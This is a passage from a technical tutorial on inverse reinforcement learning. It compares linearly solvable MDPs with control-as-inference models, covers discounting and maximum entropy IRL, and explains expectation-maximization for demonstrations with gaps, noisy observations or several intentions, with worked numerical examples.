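The proof makes no assumption about how random the dynamics are. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, reach the same result for whole trajectories. They write the expected total cost as the divergence of the controlled trajectory distribution from the product of the passive distribution and exp(−total state cost), and the minimum of this divergence is −log Z. Todorov interprets the optimal trajectory distribution as a Bayesian posterior in which exp(−q) is the likelihood of an unspecified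 measurement. The optimality variable can serve as that measurement.

When the starting state is random, the two views coincide only if each starting state has its own normalising constant, because an agent in a linearly solvable MDP cannot choose where it starts.

The inverse problems also agree, although demonstrations include actions in the graphical model and only states in a linearly solvable MDP. Given a state s and the next state s', the posterior probability of the action a between them is p(a | s) p(s' | s, a) / p̄(s' | s). This expression does not contain the reward, so the recorded actions add only a constant to the log-likelihood, and both methods fit the same reward to the same demonstrations.

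### An agent that moves the gate

In the shortcut example, choosing a road by a coin toss gives passive probabilities of 50 percent for the main road, 5 percent for an open gate and 45 percent for a closed one. Their state costs are 1, 0 and 4. The desirability of the start is 0.5 × 0.368 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.018 = 0.242. The cost-to-go is the negative log of this, 1.418, which equals the negative of the log Z found earlier.

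Todorov's 2006 paper describes the control cost as a set of prices that the agent pays to change the passive transition probabilities. Each possible next state has a price of log(u/p̄), where u is the state's probability under the agent's control and p̄ is its passive probability. The agent pays only the price of the state that occurs, or receives a payment if that price is negative.

| Outcome | Passive probability | Optimal probability | Price | State cost | Total |
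|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 50% | 76.0% | 0.418 | 1 | 1.418 |
| Shortcut, gate open | 5% | 20.6% | 1.418 | 0 | 1.418 |
| Shortcut, gate closed | 45% | 3.4% | −2.582 | 4 | 1.418 |

In any linearly solvable MDP, the sum log(u*/p̄) + v(s') equals −log G(s) whichever next state s' occurs. The log-likelihood of a trajectory therefore reduces to total reward minus log Z and a constant, without the luck terms that appear in the causal version.

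Even a driver who always took the shortcut would find the gate open on only 10 percent of trips, so no mix of the two roads can produce the agent's 20.6 percent. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar make the general version of this objection in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2010). The method gives a distribution over next states, but using it for control requires a policy over real actions that produces this distribution, and in general no such policy exists.

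Their main example is a system in which the next state is the present state plus a control and Gaussian noise. If the noise has variance 1, the present state is 0 and the cost of landing at x is x²/2, then multiplying the passive density by exp(−x²/2) gives a Gaussian with variance 1/2. Real controls can shift the distribution of the next state, but they can't make it narrower than the noise, and randomising the control only widens it.

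This discrepancy disappears in continuous time under certain conditions. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, consider noise and controls that act in the same directions, with noise amplitude σ and a control cost of ‖u‖²/(2σ²) per unit of time, where u is now a vector of forces. As the time step shrinks, the freedom to reshape the distribution stops affecting the optimal control, because the noise covers such a narrow range that log z is nearly linear across it. Multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function shifts its mean without changing its width. In practice, the restriction on the noise excludes systems with disturbances that the controls cannot counter directly, as Todorov points out.

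### When the causal version gives the same values

The causal version averages V over an action's outcomes, whereas the exact posterior uses log E[exp V]. The two are equal only if V is the same for all of the outcomes. If this holds for every action in every state that undirected behaviour can reach, then V = log β = −v in all of those states. If it fails for even one action, the causal value is lower than the exact one in that action's state and in every earlier state that can lead to it.

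Deterministic dynamics always meet the condition. So do random outcomes that do not affect later rewards, such as the colour of the next car at a junction. The gate does not meet it, so the two values of the start differ by 0.203. The two policies can still coincide when the values differ, if the difference is the same for every action in a state.

We can turn any linearly solvable MDP into a causal model by changing what counts as an action. Each action becomes the choice of a particular next state, which then follows with certainty, and the action prior becomes p̄. The control cost is then the divergence of the policy from the prior. In their 2012 chapter, Dvijotham and Todorov similarly describe these problems as deterministic MDPs with random policies and an entropy bonus. The two models of the driver therefore differ in whether opening the gate is one of the driver's choices.

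### Rewards that depend on actions

If the reward depends on the action as well as the state, exp(r_φ(s, a)) stays inside the sum over actions. We can still write the recursion as a linear Bellman equation by setting

q(s) = −log Σ_a p(a | s) exp(r_φ(s, a)),

p̄(s' | s) = exp(q(s)) Σ_a p(a | s) exp(r_φ(s, a)) p(s' | s, a).

Dvijotham and Todorov derive the equivalent result for deterministic moves, with passive dynamics proportional to exp(−cost). This is enough for planning but causes a problem for learning, because inverse methods for linearly solvable MDPs take the passive dynamics as given, and here they depend on the unknown reward.

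For the driver who used the bridge on 80 trips and the tunnel on 20, the fitted optimality likelihoods are 1 and 0.25, and these formulas give passive dynamics of 80 to 20 and a state cost of 0.470. The linearly solvable agent then exerts no control, because the passive dynamics already include its preference for the bridge. A learner who assumes passive dynamics of 50 to 50 instead explains the same trips by a difference of 1.39 between the values of the two next states.

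Enlarging the state avoids the problem. Treat the pair (s, a) as one state, with passive dynamics p(s' | s, a) p(a' | s'). These do not involve the reward, and the recursion

β_t(s, a) = exp(r_φ(s, a)) Σ_{s', a'} p(s' | s, a) p(a' | s') β_{t+1}(s', a')

has the required form for any dynamics. The price is a table with |S||A| entries instead of |S|.

### Temperature and horizon

In a linearly solvable MDP, the divergence always has weight one. Giving it weight α is equivalent to dividing every state cost q by α, which matches a graphical model with optimality likelihood exp(r/α). Behaviour therefore determines q/α but not q and α separately.

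Kappen and colleagues use two hunters on a 5 by 5 grid to show how much α matters. Either hunter can catch a hare alone, for a reward of 2, and together they can catch a stag, for a reward of 10. At a temperature of 10, the penalty for steering away from random movement is large relative to the rewards, so each hunter goes for a hare. At 0.1, they cooperate to catch the stag. An observer who assumed a temperature of one in both cases would infer rewards 100 times larger in the second case than in the first.

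β and z match exactly at every step over a fixed horizon. The match extends to first-exit problems, which end when the agent reaches a terminal state. To represent these in the graphical model, we let the agent stay in the terminal state at no further cost and keep increasing T. Todorov's 2006 method for solving such problems starts with z = 1 everywhere and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the linear Bellman equation. Each repetition is one more step of the backward pass, so the method in effect lengthens the horizon until the messages stop changing. The messages converge if the passive dynamics can reach a terminal state from every state and no state cost is negative.

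### Three kinds of discounting

With a discount factor γ below one, the agreement depends on what the factor multiplies. Levine's method sends the process to an absorbing state of zero reward with probability 1 − γ at each step. Under exact inference with state rewards, this gives

β(s) = exp(r_φ(s)) [ γ Σ_{s'} p̄(s' | s) β(s') + 1 − γ ].

This is still a linearly solvable MDP, with the absorbing state added to the passive dynamics. However, its agent can change the probability of stopping by incurring a control cost, and since stopping ends all further costs, it stops sooner than the discount factor implies.

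Todorov instead multiplies all future costs by γ, including the future divergences. Then

z(s) = exp(−q(s)) Σ_{s'} p̄(s' | s) z(s')^γ,

which is no longer linear. Dvijotham and Todorov exclude discounted problems from their 2012 chapter for this reason. *Inverse Optimization* (2021), a survey, gives a third form, in which the weight of a trajectory contains exp(γ^t r) for the reward at time t. This discounts the rewards but not the divergences.

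Suppose a driver goes from A to B and then leaves by one of two exits, one free and the other with a toll of 2. Under the passive dynamics the two exits are equally likely, the toll is the only cost, and γ = 0.5. Time starts at zero in A, so the third form multiplies the toll by γ² = 0.25.

| Discounting | Desirability of A | Free exit, as a share of trips that reach an exit |
|---|---|---|
| Absorbing state, exact inference | 0.892 | 88% |
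| All future costs | 0.827 | 73% |
| Rewards only | 0.803 | 62% |

The absorbing state leaves the preference for the free exit as strong as it would be without discounting. The causal version treats absorption as an outcome the agent can't influence, so it values an action at r + γE[V]. If the dynamics are otherwise deterministic, this is Todorov's discounted recursion. So with discounting, Todorov's agent can match the causal version but differ from the exact posterior.

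### Does maximum entropy IRL assume uniform passive dynamics?

In Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, the question is which control problem the 2008 method inverts, since Ziebart and colleagues had derived it by estimating a distribution over trajectories. Dvijotham and Todorov compare two formulas. For a given starting state, the optimal agent in a first-exit problem produces a trajectory with probability

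p̄(τ) exp(−Σ_t q(s_t)) / z(s_1),

where p̄(τ) is its probability under the passive dynamics. The maximum entropy model gives it a probability proportional to exp(−Σ_t c(s_t)), where c is the fitted cost. Dvijotham and Todorov conclude that the two are identical when the passive dynamics are uniform, so that maximum entropy IRL inverts a linearly solvable MDP of that kind.

The conclusion needs a correction when states differ in their number of successors. If state s has k(s) possible next states and the passive dynamics choose among them evenly, p̄(τ) is the product of 1/k(s_t) along the trajectory. The two distributions then coincide if

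c(s) = q(s) + log k(s)

in every state that the trajectory leaves. When k is constant and all trajectories have the same length, the extra term cancels and the claim holds as stated. Otherwise, the same costs produce different behaviour in the two models.

In Ziebart and colleagues' example of three equally good routes, the maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. A linearly solvable agent with equal route costs and uniform passive dynamics instead takes the separate route half the time, which is the probability a uniform action prior gives it. For this agent to take each route a third of the time, the state cost at the junction where the other two routes divide must be lower by log 2, or 0.69. A learner that fits a separate, unconstrained cost for every state makes this adjustment automatically, so the two methods predict the same route probabilities but infer different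 costs.

The shift matters even with constant k if trips vary in length. On a grid with four moves from every square, the number of paths can grow fourfold with each step, so the maximum entropy sum over paths of all lengths is guaranteed to converge only if the cost per step exceeds log 4, about 1.39. With uniform passive dynamics, any non-negative cost is enough, because the factor of 1/4 per step offsets the growth in the number of paths.

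Dvijotham and Todorov also criticise the restriction to uniform passive dynamics, because physical systems often have passive dynamics that a controller can exploit, as in walking. This criticism applies to the formula they compare, which contains no transition probabilities. The graphical model doesn't have this restriction, because its passive dynamics come from both the action prior and the true dynamics. It can represent any passive dynamics if each action selects the next state and the action prior equals the desired passive transition probabilities.

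### Learning values before costs

The linear Bellman equation also suggests a faster way to learn. Dvijotham and Todorov's algorithm OptV takes the passive dynamics and a set of observed transitions from s_n to s'_n, and chooses v to minimise the negative log-likelihood

L(v) = Σ_n v(s'_n) + Σ_n log Σ_{s'} p̄(s' | s_n) exp(−v(s')).

This function is convex in v. It depends on the data only through how often each state begins a transition and how often each state ends one. Afterwards, the costs follow from an explicit formula:

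q(s) = v(s) + log Σ_{s'} p̄(s' | s) exp(−v(s')).

OptV never solves a control problem. The other algorithm, OptQ, fits the costs directly and must solve the linear equation for z at every step of the fit. Maximum entropy IRL also has to solve the control problem repeatedly, because it needs Z(φ) for each new reward.

The algorithms nevertheless maximise the same likelihood. When we add up the terms of L(v) along a complete trajectory and substitute the formula for q, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total state cost plus log z of the starting state. This is the negative of the conditional objective. OptV and OptQ therefore give identical results if every state has its own free parameter.

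Dvijotham and Todorov compared the methods on grids with obstacles. The agent could try to move to any neighbouring square, including diagonally. Each move succeeded with probability 0.9 and otherwise led to a random other neighbour. The discount factor was 0.5. The data were exact visitation frequencies, not samples, from the optimal policy of this ordinary MDP. Maximum entropy IRL and OptQ gave the same result as OptV but took about 20 times as long. OptV's inferred policy had an expected cost 6 percent above the optimum on the grid of size 9 and 0.3 percent above it on the grid of size 40. Two earlier methods recovered the policy exactly, but they were slower and did not recover a cost function.

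The excess cost arises because the demonstrator was not a linearly solvable agent. To apply OptV anyway, Dvijotham and Todorov constructed a linearly solvable MDP in which imitating any real action costs the same as taking it in the original problem. For an original state cost l(s), this requires q(s) = l(s) − D, where D is the divergence of the action's outcomes from the passive dynamics. On the grid, D is 1.56 in an open square with eight neighbours and 0.70 in a corner with three. The graphical model has the same uniform passive dynamics when its dynamics are averaged over a uniform action prior, but it sets q(s) = l(s) without subtracting D. The two constructions therefore treat corners and squares beside obstacles differently.

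Discounting also complicates the comparison, because equal policies in this experiment do not imply equal costs. Dvijotham and Todorov derived the link with maximum entropy IRL for first-exit problems, whereas the grid problem was discounted. An undiscounted model can reproduce the same transition probabilities, but its cost in each state is lower than the discounted model's by (1 − γ)v(s), which is half the cost-to-go here.

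OptV did better at swinging a pendulum upright, a problem in the class it was designed for. On a 70 by 70 grid of positions and velocities, its policy was almost exactly optimal, with an average cost of 13.06. The two methods that had recovered the earlier grid policies exactly had average costs of 41.15 and 57.21, although Dvijotham and Todorov gave them only a coarse set of actions to limit the running time.

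### Features on values and features on costs

Tables with one entry per state are impractical for large problems, so both approaches use features, and their results then differ. Maximum entropy IRL usually makes the cost q a weighted sum of features, while OptV makes the value function v a weighted sum of features. The formula that computes q from v contains a logarithm of a sum of exponentials, so a value function that is linear in its weights gives costs that are nonlinear in them.

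An example with a single feature shows this. Suppose a state has value w, and its two equally likely successors are terminal states with values 0 and w. The cost of the starting state is w + log(½ + ½exp(−w)). When w increases from 1 to 2, this cost rises from 0.62 to 1.43, while the cost of the successor with value w rises from 1 to 2. A cost function with one feature would keep these two costs in a fixed ratio.

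The two fits also match different statistics. With features on costs, the model's expected feature totals over whole trajectories equal those of the demonstrations. With features on values, the model's expected next-state features, averaged over the states in the data, equal the observed average. If the features can represent both the true costs and the true values, either method recovers the right behaviour from unlimited data. Otherwise, the two methods approximate it differently.

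Cost features are usually easier to design, since it is simpler to list what makes a road unpleasant than what makes a location good. Dvijotham and Todorov reply that earlier methods need features for both costs and values in large problems, because they must approximate a value function or a policy while solving the control problem. The choice of value features mattered in their own experiments. In a task that required a pendulum to swing back and forth like a metronome, OptV did poorly on 12,000 transitions when it used a separate value for each state. It did much better with ten smooth features, but only after the algorithm had adjusted their positions and shapes to the data.

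*Multiscale Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Diffusion Wavelets* (Ha and Choi, 2016) derives value features from the passive dynamics. The features group states among which the uncontrolled process mixes quickly. For a robot in a 25-room building modeled with 2,500 states, 421 of these features recovered the values and costs closely. With only 25 features, some error remained, but the estimates still showed which groups of rooms the robot preferred.

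The choice also affects what a learner can reuse. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* notes that a reward function can guide a new policy under different dynamics, whereas a value function may require dynamics similar to the original ones. For example, closing a bridge changes the values of all the roads leading to it but not the cost of driving on each road. OptV can still compute those costs with its explicit formula, but any error in the fitted values carries over into them.

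## When is expectation-maximization needed, and what does it infer?

Expectation-maximization (EM) fits a model when part of the data is missing. It alternates between an E-step, which uses the current parameters to compute the probability of each possible value of the missing data, and an M-step, which refits the parameters using those probabilities. In Levine's statement of inverse reinforcement learning, the data contain every state, action and optimality variable, so EM is not needed.

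Ordinary reward learning needs no E-step because the demonstrations are complete. It does average over unrecorded trajectories, as an E-step might, but that average comes from the derivative of log Z(φ), where the trajectories serve as alternatives to the demonstrations.

### EM for control

EM has been used for longer in control, where the reward is known and the goal is to find a policy. The event O = 1 is the observation, and the whole trajectory is the missing data. The E-step computes the posterior over trajectories under the current policy, and the M-step fits a new policy to that posterior. Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton applied EM this way to one-step problems in 1997. Levine compares Attias's 2003 planner to Baum–Welch, the version of EM for hidden Markov models, and describes Toussaint and Storkey's 2006 method as based on EM.

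In the example with the bridge and the tunnel, the optimality likelihoods are 1 and 0.25. The initial policy uses each route half the time. The first E-step gives the bridge a posterior probability of 80 percent, and the M-step makes this posterior the new policy. The next two rounds raise the bridge's share to 94 and then 98.5 percent, and it approaches 100 percent with further rounds. The marginal likelihood of optimality rises from 0.625 to 0.85, then 0.956, and approaches 1.

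Levine warns that many EM-style policy search methods handle risk badly. Suppose the actions −1 and +1 have high reward, the action 0 has low reward, and the policy can have only one peak. The M-step then centres the policy on 0, the worst action, because this gives the best single-peaked fit to samples of both high-reward actions.

### EM for rewards

When the reward is unknown and the demonstrations have gaps, we can split each trajectory τ into an observed part y and a hidden part h. Define

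Z_y(φ) = Σ_h p(y, h) exp(R_φ(y, h)).

This is the sum that defines Z(φ), with y held fixed. In the directed model, it is the probability that undirected behaviour would agree with y and be optimal throughout. Dividing it by Z(φ) gives the probability of y given optimality, so the objective for N demonstrations is

L(φ) = (1/N) Σ_i log Z_{y_i}(φ) − log Z(φ).

If nothing is hidden, Z_y has a single term and L is the conditional objective for complete demonstrations. Otherwise its gradient is

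∇L(φ) = (1/N) Σ_i E[∇R_φ(τ) | y_i, O = 1] − E[∇R_φ(τ) | O = 1].

The first average fills in the missing part using the current reward. The second is the same as before.

For a linear reward φ·f, the E-step computes the expected feature totals given what was observed, using the old parameters:

f̂ = (1/N) Σ_i E[f(y_i, h) | y_i, O = 1; φ_old].

The M-step then chooses φ to maximise φ·f̂ − log Z(φ). This is the ordinary maximum entropy objective with f̂ in place of the recorded feature averages, so it is concave. Wang, Schuurmans and Zhao (2012) prove this equivalence for exponential models in general in *The Latent Maximum Entropy Principle*.

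A round of EM never lowers L. By Jensen's inequality, any distribution q over the hidden part gives

log Z_y(φ) ≥ E_q[log p(y, h) + R_φ(y, h) − log q(h)],

with equality when q is the posterior of h. The E-step makes the two sides equal at the old parameters, and the M-step then raises the resulting lower bound on L. The guarantee requires an exact log Z(φ), because an estimate that is too low can make L appear to rise when it has fallen.

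Wang and colleagues derive the same algorithm differently. They seek the distribution with the highest entropy whose feature averages match those of the data after the missing parts are filled in using that distribution. Because the unknown distribution appears on both sides of this condition, the exact solution need not be exponential, so they drop a term from the derivative to obtain an exponential form. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data* (2019) criticises EM methods for inheriting this approximation. The criticism does not apply to the graphical-model derivation, which has the exponential form by definition and needs only maximum likelihood.

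EM is convenient but not required, even with hidden data. For a small problem, the backward pass can also compute Z_y(φ) exactly if it keeps only the recorded state and action at each observed step. Gradient ascent can then maximise L directly. EM is useful when a program for complete demonstrations already exists, because the M-step can call it unchanged. However, each M-step must solve a whole inverse reinforcement learning problem.

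### An example with 100 journeys

Suppose a driver makes 100 journeys, each by route A, B or C. We know that 40 were on A, 15 on B and 5 on C. The other 40 were on either B or C, but we don't know which. Each route has its own reward, and the action prior is uniform.

If the rewards start equal, the E-step divides the unclear journeys evenly, 20 to each route, which brings the totals to 35 for B and 25 for C. The M-step sets the rewards so that the model predicts these counts, and the next E-step divides the unclear journeys in the ratio 35 to 25.

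| E-step | Unclear journeys assigned to B | Total for B | Total for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 35 | 25 |
| 2 | 23.3 | 38.3 | 21.7 |
| 3 | 25.6 | 40.6 | 19.4 |
| Limit | 30 | 45 | 15 |

EM converges more slowly when a larger share of the journeys is unclear. Here, two thirds of the 60 journeys on B or C are unclear, so each round leaves two thirds of the previous distance to 45. In the limit, EM divides the unclear journeys between B and C three to one, the same ratio as the clear ones.

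If we drop the unclear journeys instead, A accounts for 40 of the remaining 60.

| Method | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | −0.12 | 0 | −1.10 |
| Dropping unclear journeys | 0 | −0.98 | −2.08 |

Both methods give the same difference between B and C, 1.10. They give different results for A because every journey on A is clear, so dropping unclear journeys removes evidence only for the alternatives to A.

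EM gives the right answer here only if journeys on B and C were equally likely to go unidentified. Suppose a camera on B identified every car that used it. All 40 unclear journeys would then have taken C, making C the more popular route, with 45 journeys to B's 15. When the reason for a gap in the data is evidence about the path, the E-step has to include it. For example, if a drone loses sight of a person only under trees, the sum over h should include only paths that are under trees during the gaps.

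### Why the objective is no longer concave

With a linear reward, log Z(φ) is convex, so subtracting it gives a concave objective when the data are complete. When the data are incomplete, the objective also includes log Z_y(φ), which is convex for the same reason. The objective is then a difference of two convex functions and can have several local maxima. Its Hessian is the average covariance of the features given the observations, minus their covariance under the model. The objective curves upwards in any direction where the first covariance is larger.

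A driver with one preference is enough to produce two peaks. Suppose the only feature is traffic, which is 0 on road A, +1 on the busy road B and −1 on the quiet road C. Of 100 journeys, 10 took A and 90 took either B or C. Apart from a constant, the objective is

L(φ) = 0.9 log(exp(φ) + exp(−φ)) − log(1 + exp(φ) + exp(−φ)).

The likelihood has equal maxima at φ = ±2.18 and a minimum at φ = 0. We can infer from the record that the driver cares about traffic, but not whether they seek or avoid it. If EM starts at exactly zero, it stays there, because the E-step divides the unclear journeys evenly between B and C and the M-step then returns zero. From any other start, it moves to the maximum on the same side of zero.

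The 100-journey example has only one peak because each route has its own reward and the clear journeys determine the ratio between B and C.

When there are several peaks, EM is usually run from several random starting points. Wang and colleagues then keep the solution with the highest entropy, whereas maximum likelihood would keep the one that makes the observations most probable. They report that choosing by entropy generally gives better estimates from small samples. In the traffic example, though, the solution with the highest entropy is φ = 0, which predicts that a third of journeys take A when only a tenth did. Random starts avoid this solution, but the entropy rule itself does not exclude it. Likelihood is the more natural criterion for the graphical model, at least when there is plenty of data.

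### Trajectories with gaps

*Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data* (Bogert, Lin and colleagues, 2016) applies the latent maximum entropy method to inverse reinforcement learning. If the learner ignores hidden steps, a feature that is active only in hidden places has a gradient of zero, so the learner may never find a weight for it.

Bogert and colleagues simulated a drone watching a fugitive cross a grid of 12 sectors. Forest covers some sectors and hides the fugitive's position and actions there. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9. The reward has three features: a penalty for moving, reaching a safe sector and reaching a penalty sector. The learner received up to 50 trajectories of five steps, and EM used ten random starts. Bogert and colleagues averaged the inverse learning error over 100 runs.

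When the same sectors were always hidden, EM's error fell to zero with enough data, but the error of the method that ignored hidden steps stayed well above zero. An earlier method, which matches behaviour only in visible states, also reached zero error, but unlike EM, it requires the hidden sectors to be the same in every trajectory.

In a second experiment, a person sorted 24 balls into two bins by colour. Half the balls were soft clay, which a firm grip deforms. Part of each action was unobserved, because motion capture and video recorded the movements but not the force of the grip. The E-step could infer the grip from the timing, because the state included the duration of the previous action and gentle handling is slower on average. A robot arm then sorted balls using the reward learned from this single demonstration.

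| Method | Balls sorted correctly | Dropped | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the hidden grip | 23 | 1 | 11 |
| Earlier method for visible states | 21 | 3 | 5 |
| EM | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| Grip labelled by hand | 23 | 1 | 0 |

EM and the labelled data led to the same handling of every type of ball, but to different rewards. Gentle handling of the two kinds of clay ball received weights of 0.50 each with labels, but 0.37 and 0.01 with EM. The weight of 0.01 was enough to produce the right behaviour here, but it might not be if gentle handling took the robot longer or caused more drops.

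Occlusion is common when robots watch other robots. Bogert and Doshi give the example of two experts who work close together and block each other from view, in *Scaling Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Multiple Robots under Occlusion*. The E-step takes a lot of computation when gaps are long, because the number of ways to fill a gap grows exponentially with its length, so practical versions sample from them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data* found that this sampling becomes less effective as gaps lengthen, and computes the likelihood directly instead. *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (2021) also sums over the hidden part directly, and adds a prior on the reward.

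Speed matters if the learner has to act on what it learns. Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018), in *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested a robot that watches two guards patrol a hallway and then tries to reach a goal unseen. Their version of EM processes one trajectory at a time, starting from the previous reward weights and combining the new expected features with a running average. It learned about as accurately as batch EM, which uses the full data set, and was up to four times faster. With the online version, the robot reached the goal in about 65 percent of runs when it could see everything, while its success rate with batch EM never exceeded 40 percent.

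Much of that difference came from time limits. Batch EM ran out of time in more than half of the runs when little was visible, and in 10 percent when everything was visible. The faster version saves time by not recomputing the old expected features when the reward changes. Arora and colleagues prove that the likelihood keeps rising only if the earlier data greatly outnumber the new data.

When outcomes are random, missing data can be inferred with either the exact posterior or its causal version. Suppose the record shows that a driver chose the gated shortcut but not what happened next. The exact posterior gives an 86 percent probability that the gate was open, while the causal version gives 10 percent. Unless the journeys were selected by outcome, the causal figure is correct and the M-step should be a maximum causal entropy fit.

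### Noisy observations

A learner may also have a record of every step that is unreliable. Let ω be this record, and suppose we know the observation model p(ω | τ), the probability of the record given the true trajectory. The E-step then uses

p(τ | ω, O = 1; φ) ∝ p(ω | τ) p(τ | O = 1; φ).

A gap is the special case in which the observation says nothing about the hidden steps. The M-step does not change.

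*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (Shahryari and Doshi, 2017) applies this to a robot that hides from a patrolling robot and listens to it. Loudness falls with the square of distance, so a single measurement suggests where the patroller is, but only a change in loudness shows whether it is approaching. Shahryari and Doshi therefore fit a curve to the loudness within each time step and treat the curve as the observation. The posterior combines this curve with the patroller's dynamics and the current estimate of its policy. Because there are too many trajectories to sum over, the E-step uses Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws one state or action given its neighbours.

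The comparison method picks the most probable state and action at each step from the sound alone, then treats them as observed. In simulations, it fell further behind EM as the noise increased. In physical trials, the hidden robot had 30 minutes to learn the patrol and reach a goal unseen. It succeeded in 7 of 10 runs with EM, 4 of 10 with the comparison method, and 1 of 10 when it set off at a random time. The difference between 7 and 4 successes could easily be due to chance, so the simulations are the stronger evidence.

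*IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (2022) extends maximum causal entropy to noisy observations and also uses EM. All these methods depend on the observation model. If the learner underestimates the noise, the reward inferred by EM will reflect recording errors as if they were preferences.

### Several intentions in one data set

Complete trajectories can still have a hidden label. A data set may mix drivers who want different things, without saying which driver made which trip. In 2011 Babeş-Vroman and colleagues proposed an EM method for a known number of intentions. Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2018), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, develop a maximum entropy version. Let intention j have reward parameters φ_j and a share ψ_j of the demonstrations. The E-step computes the probability that demonstration i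 came from intention j:

ρ_ij = ψ_j p(τ_i | O = 1; φ_j) / Σ_k ψ_k p(τ_i | O = 1; φ_k).

The M-step sets ψ_j to the average of ρ_ij over the demonstrations. It then fits the reward for each intention j separately, weighting demonstration i by ρ_ij. Each intention needs its own partition function because otherwise an intention that gives high reward to everything would be assigned all the demonstrations.

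Rajasekaran and colleagues simulated 25 aggressive drivers, who cut in front of other cars, and 25 evasive drivers, who kept their distance from other cars. A single reward produced a driver who did neither. EM with two intentions, the correct number, often converged to a poor local optimum that put all 50 demonstrations in one group.

They let the number of groups vary. In each round, a demonstration can start a new group with a probability set by a parameter α, and the algorithm removes groups that are assigned little probability. The algorithm found the two driving styles in fewer than 20 rounds. It takes only one gradient step per reward in each M-step, which is enough to keep the likelihood from falling if the step is small. A round took about 0.9 to 1.4 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for a single reward.

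The likelihood of the demonstrations was about 10⁻¹¹ with one reward and 1.5 × 10⁻³ with several. The recovery of the two known styles is better evidence for the larger model than this higher likelihood, because extra groups can only improve the best possible fit to the training data.

A learner cannot infer intentions from some datasets. Suppose 100 drivers make one trip each, and 80 take the bridge and 20 the tunnel. All 100 may mildly prefer the bridge, or 80 may always choose the bridge and 20 always the tunnel. Both explanations give the data the same likelihood, so the learner needs several choices from each driver to distinguish them.

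Varied behaviour may also come from one reward with several good solutions. Freymuth, Becker and Neumann argue in *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards* (2021) that many methods miss this because their policies can represent only one solution at a time. Their method builds a single reward as a sum of discriminators, each trained to correct the sum so far, and samples from a policy with many components. In a path-planning task, a new policy trained on this reward found good routes that the original training had not explored. A robot with a single reward for all routes can switch to another when one is blocked. If the learner had instead inferred a separate intention for each route, it would have mistaken different ways of reaching the same goal for different preferences.

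Work on several intentions is still active. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes a study that used EM to group students into types by their behaviour, using 17 discrete features. According to the paper, most methods for several intentions, including the one in that study, need discrete states and do not extend to large continuous problems. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) lets the intention change within a demonstration. At each step, a learned function of the current observation gives the probability of each intention, and the corresponding reward determines the action probabilities. EM learns this function together with the rewards.

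### Hidden options

A long task often consists of parts, such as walking to a box, pushing it aside and entering the room behind it. Reinforcement learning researchers call a reusable skill for one such part an option. Demonstrations seldom include labels showing where one option ends and the next begins.

In *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*, Chen, Lan and Aggarwal (2022) treat the option at each step as hidden. They add the previous option to the state and the choice of the next option to the action. In the E-step, a neural network samples a sequence of options for each demonstration. In the M-step, they run adversarial inverse reinforcement learning with the completed sequences as ordinary demonstrations. The policy objective also includes a directed information term, which rewards options that are predictable from the trajectory so far. Without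 this term, the options may stop affecting behavior, leaving a single policy for the whole task.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots, with tasks of 1,000 steps and three training runs each.

| Task | Demonstrator | Full method | Without directed information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 3,140 | 3,502 | 1,841 |
| Walker (two-legged robot) | 5,318 | 4,354 | 3,951 |
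| Ant that must push a box aside | 116 | 114 | 82 |

The numbers are average total rewards. The directed information term helped on all three tasks, most clearly on Hopper. The experiment does not show how much EM contributed, because Chen and colleagues did not compare inferred options with correct labels. High reward also does not show that the options match the parts a person would recognise.

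### Demonstrations of mixed quality

So far, every demonstration has counted as optimal. If some are careless, one might try to treat the optimality variables as hidden and let EM infer them. Taken literally, this does not work. Summing over both values of every O_t gives

Σ_O p(τ, O; φ) = p(τ),

which does not depend on the reward. In terms of the earlier simulation, if we keep all the random trips and lose the record of the coin tosses, the trips tell us nothing about the coins.

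To learn a reward, we need an assumption about how good and careless demonstrations differ. One option is to assume that a share λ of the demonstrations follow the posterior given optimality and the rest are undirected:

p(τ; φ, λ) = λ p(τ) exp(R_φ(τ)) / Z(φ) + (1 − λ) p(τ).

This is the model for two intentions, with one reward fixed at zero. The E-step gives a demonstration more weight when exp(R_φ(τ)) is large relative to Z(φ). The M-step then fits the reward to the weighted demonstrations.

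The share λ and the strength of the preference are hard to estimate separately. If 80 of 100 single trips use the bridge, every driver may be choosing carefully and preferring the bridge four to one, or 60 drivers may always use the bridge while the other 40 toss a coin, which also gives 80 bridge trips on average. Any λ from 0.6 to 1 fits equally well with a suitable reward. Longer demonstrations help because a careful driver shows the same preferences at many junctions, unlike an undirected one.

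Rajasekaran and colleagues had a similar problem in a second driving experiment, with 50 demonstrations from a robot simulator. Their algorithm found groups of 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1. The two large groups matched the evasive and aggressive styles, and the other ten demonstrations were inconsistent with both. Separating those ten kept them from distorting the rewards inferred for the two large groups. But the algorithm detects inconsistency, not poor quality. If many drivers made the same mistake, their demonstrations would form a large group of their own, and EM would infer a reward that makes the mistake look intentional.

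## What changes when the reward itself is treated as uncertain?

Maximum likelihood and EM each return a single reward, even when many rewards explain the demonstrations almost equally well. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior p(φ) over the reward parameters and computes a posterior, the probability of each reward given the demonstrations D = (τ_1, …, τ_N):

p(φ | D) = p(φ) ∏_i p(τ_i | O_{1:T} = 1; φ) / p(D).

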